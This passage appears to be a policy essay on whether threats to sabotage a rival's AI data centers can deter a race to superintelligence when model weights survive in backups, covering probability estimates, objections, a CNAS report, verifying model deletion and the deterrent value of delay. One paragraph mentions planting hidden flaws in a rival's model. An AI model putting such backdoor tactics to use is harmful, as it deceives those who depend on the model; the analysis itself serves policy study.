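| Data centers and a wider war (K = 300) | 25 percent | 27 percent |

A threat to destroy only data centers is noticeably weaker if the weights survive. Their survival makes almost no difference when the threatened state fears a wider war, because the harm from war would far outweigh the model's value. But a threat of wider war is harder to believe, since the attacker would suffer too. Deterrence by sabotage appealed to its supporters partly because sabotage seemed less damaging to the attacker than war and more credible as a threat.

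Surviving weights also make an attack less likely, because the attacker gains less from it. Missile submarines have a similar effect in nuclear strategy. A state that can't destroy its enemy's submarines has less reason to strike first, which makes a crisis less dangerous. However, backups of an AI model also make it safer to race to develop AI.

### Objections and replies

Delaney recasts the argument as three claims, with the United States ahead and China as the possible attacker. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to cause the six-month delay. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent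 chance that all three claims hold.

Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Surviving weights could lower both 60 percent estimates, because China would achieve less by attacking and the United States would have less reason to give in. If each fell to 50 percent, the product would be 17.5 percent.

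Hendrycks replied to early critics in an article written with Khoja. Delaney's review draws on both that reply and the critics, and doesn't always distinguish their points from his own.

One objection is that there is no clear point in an AI project at which a rival has to act, so the United States could expand its clusters in steps too small to provoke an attack. Supporters of deterrence answer that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also start with mild sabotage and escalate gradually, which would show the United States where the limits were.

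Other critics doubt that China would feel threatened enough to attack. Even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might not be defenseless. China might also expect to stay close behind by stealing American weights. The counterargument is that China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same model. If so, surviving weights would matter less than surviving chips.

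Fear of escalation is perhaps the most serious objection. No two nuclear powers have fought a major war directly, and an attack on American soil could start one. Delaney answers that governments will take very large risks to avoid losing their sovereignty. China might also doubt any American promise not to exploit a lead, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States became dominant.

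The objection most relevant to surviving weights is that sabotage may fail, because the United States could continue training in hardened underground sites or divide it among many locations. Delaney replies that AI computing is still very concentrated, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. He adds that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Backups offer little protection against such a claim, because American generals might refuse to use the model until engineers had retested it or gone back to an older version.

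### What CNAS recommends

None of the nine recommendations in the summary of the August 2026 CNAS report calls for a strike, although press coverage made the report sound like a proposal to bomb China. The closest is the recommended exercise on stopping China from developing AGI.

CNAS also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, opening diplomatic channels with China and allies, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would work even against a model with many backups, because the attacker can end the rival's monopoly by getting its own copy, without destroying the rival's.

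The report suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in a passage that TechRadar quotes. If that is right, cyberattacks are a more credible threat than missiles. But a cyberattack that only shuts down a cluster leaves the offsite weights intact, just as a bombing would.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the state-run Global Times, likens armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stresses that both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. A newspaper's warning is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do, but it does suggest that an American government could not count on China to treat a strike on data centers as a limited move in a technology race.

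### When to strike

An attacker that strikes before a dangerous model exists would have to justify an act of war with forecasts, which its allies and its own public might not believe. Waiting until a model has shown dangerous abilities would give it better evidence, but by then a copy of the finished weights may be in storage.

The speed of AI progress complicates the choice. Delaney notes that if progress is very fast, China may not notice the danger in time, and if it is slow, the United States may never gain a lead large enough to justify an attack. He thinks progress over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Surviving weights shorten that time for an attacker that wants to keep its rival from ever having the model, because it has to strike before training ends. An attacker that only wants to limit the model's use can still strike afterward.

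It may not be clear when training has produced the model that the attacker fears. CNAS describes a sequence in which both states pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it, and finally both do. It warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A developer can also keep improving a finished model through post-training, so weights that seemed harmless on the day of the attack could later become the basis for a more dangerous model.

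*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI development. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing usual government procedures. If officials also believed that a finished model would survive any attack, they would have even less time, and more reason to act on poor evidence. The tracking and exercises that CNAS recommends could reduce this danger by letting officials settle some of the questions before a crisis.

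### Deleting a model and proving it

If bombing can't remove a model, the attacker might demand that the owner delete it. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that rolling back AI capabilities may require deleting models, and that verifying deletion appears difficult.

It is hard to verify that every copy of the weights is gone because the files are small. An inspector can watch an engineer destroy a disk, or have a computer fill its entire memory with random data and check the result. Either method shows that one device no longer holds the weights, but cannot rule out other copies. A frontier model may fit on a single disk, which uses no power and gives off no heat while it sits in a drawer.

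If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would have a 59 percent chance of finding every copy if there were five, and a 35 percent chance if there were ten. Even if they found all ten, they could not be sure that there had been no others.

Destroying the decryption key would make every encrypted copy useless at once, but the owner could hide a copy of the key more easily than a disk. No agreement to destroy keys or copies could cover published models.

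An agreement could instead limit the hardware. A large training cluster uses as much power as a city, so inspectors have a much better chance of finding it. Such limits could prevent new frontier training and large-scale use. They would be much less effective against a few hidden servers running an old model. If the agreement collapsed, the model's owner could quickly run it on more chips.

Delaney argues that a lasting standoff depends on verification, because a state that can't check its rival's behavior has reason to break the agreement first. Such an agreement is still possible if weights can't be deleted, but it would have to allow the models that already exist and focus on preventing stronger ones. Diplomacy toward one has barely begun. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

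### How each side might respond

An attacker that knows the weights will survive may strike more than the training clusters. To limit use of the model, it would also have to strike ordinary computers that serve hospitals, banks and the public. This would harm more civilians and make the attack harder to present as limited. If there were copies in other countries, the attacker would have to either leave them alone or widen the war.

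The attacker could also strike repeatedly to stop the defender from rebuilding. In the 2026 simulation, this caused the longest delay. But repeated attacks amount to a continuing war, and the defender would have time to retaliate, improve its defenses and find new suppliers. The attacks would also make a settlement harder to reach.

The defender can prepare by storing copies of the weights in more places and spreading its chips over more sites, though extra copies make theft easier and scattered chips make training less efficient. Both measures might also alarm the rival, which could see them as preparation for a race it would soon be unable to stop. The rival might then attack before the defender had finished.

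Advice to governments therefore depends on whether the adviser wants sabotage to remain possible. Delaney suggests that people who favor deterrence should oppose the highest level of security for AI projects, because weaker security could let rivals see what a project was doing and disrupt it by cyberattack, making missiles less necessary. He thinks those who would rather have America race to superintelligence should want hardened data centers, training spread across many sites and a credible promise of severe retaliation. He recommends verification research and AI safety work to both groups.

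### Whether delay is enough to deter

Skeptics can argue that if the weights survive, a state can threaten only to slow a rival's program, not to stop it. A rival that believes superintelligence will bring lasting dominance might accept the loss of its clusters and a two-year delay if it still expected to build it first. It would be especially hard to deter if its stored model were good enough to help it rebuild.

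Supporters can answer that a race depends on who finishes first, so the threat of a long delay may be enough to deter a state. A state that is seven months ahead has little to gain from a dash that would set it back two years. This answer holds only if the rival keeps advancing during the delay. If retaliation destroyed the rival's clusters too, both states would have their old models and few chips, and the lead might hardly change.

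The threat of delay is therefore most convincing when the leading state has only a small lead and the attacker can protect its own program. It is least convincing against a state that has a long lead or needs only the model it already has.
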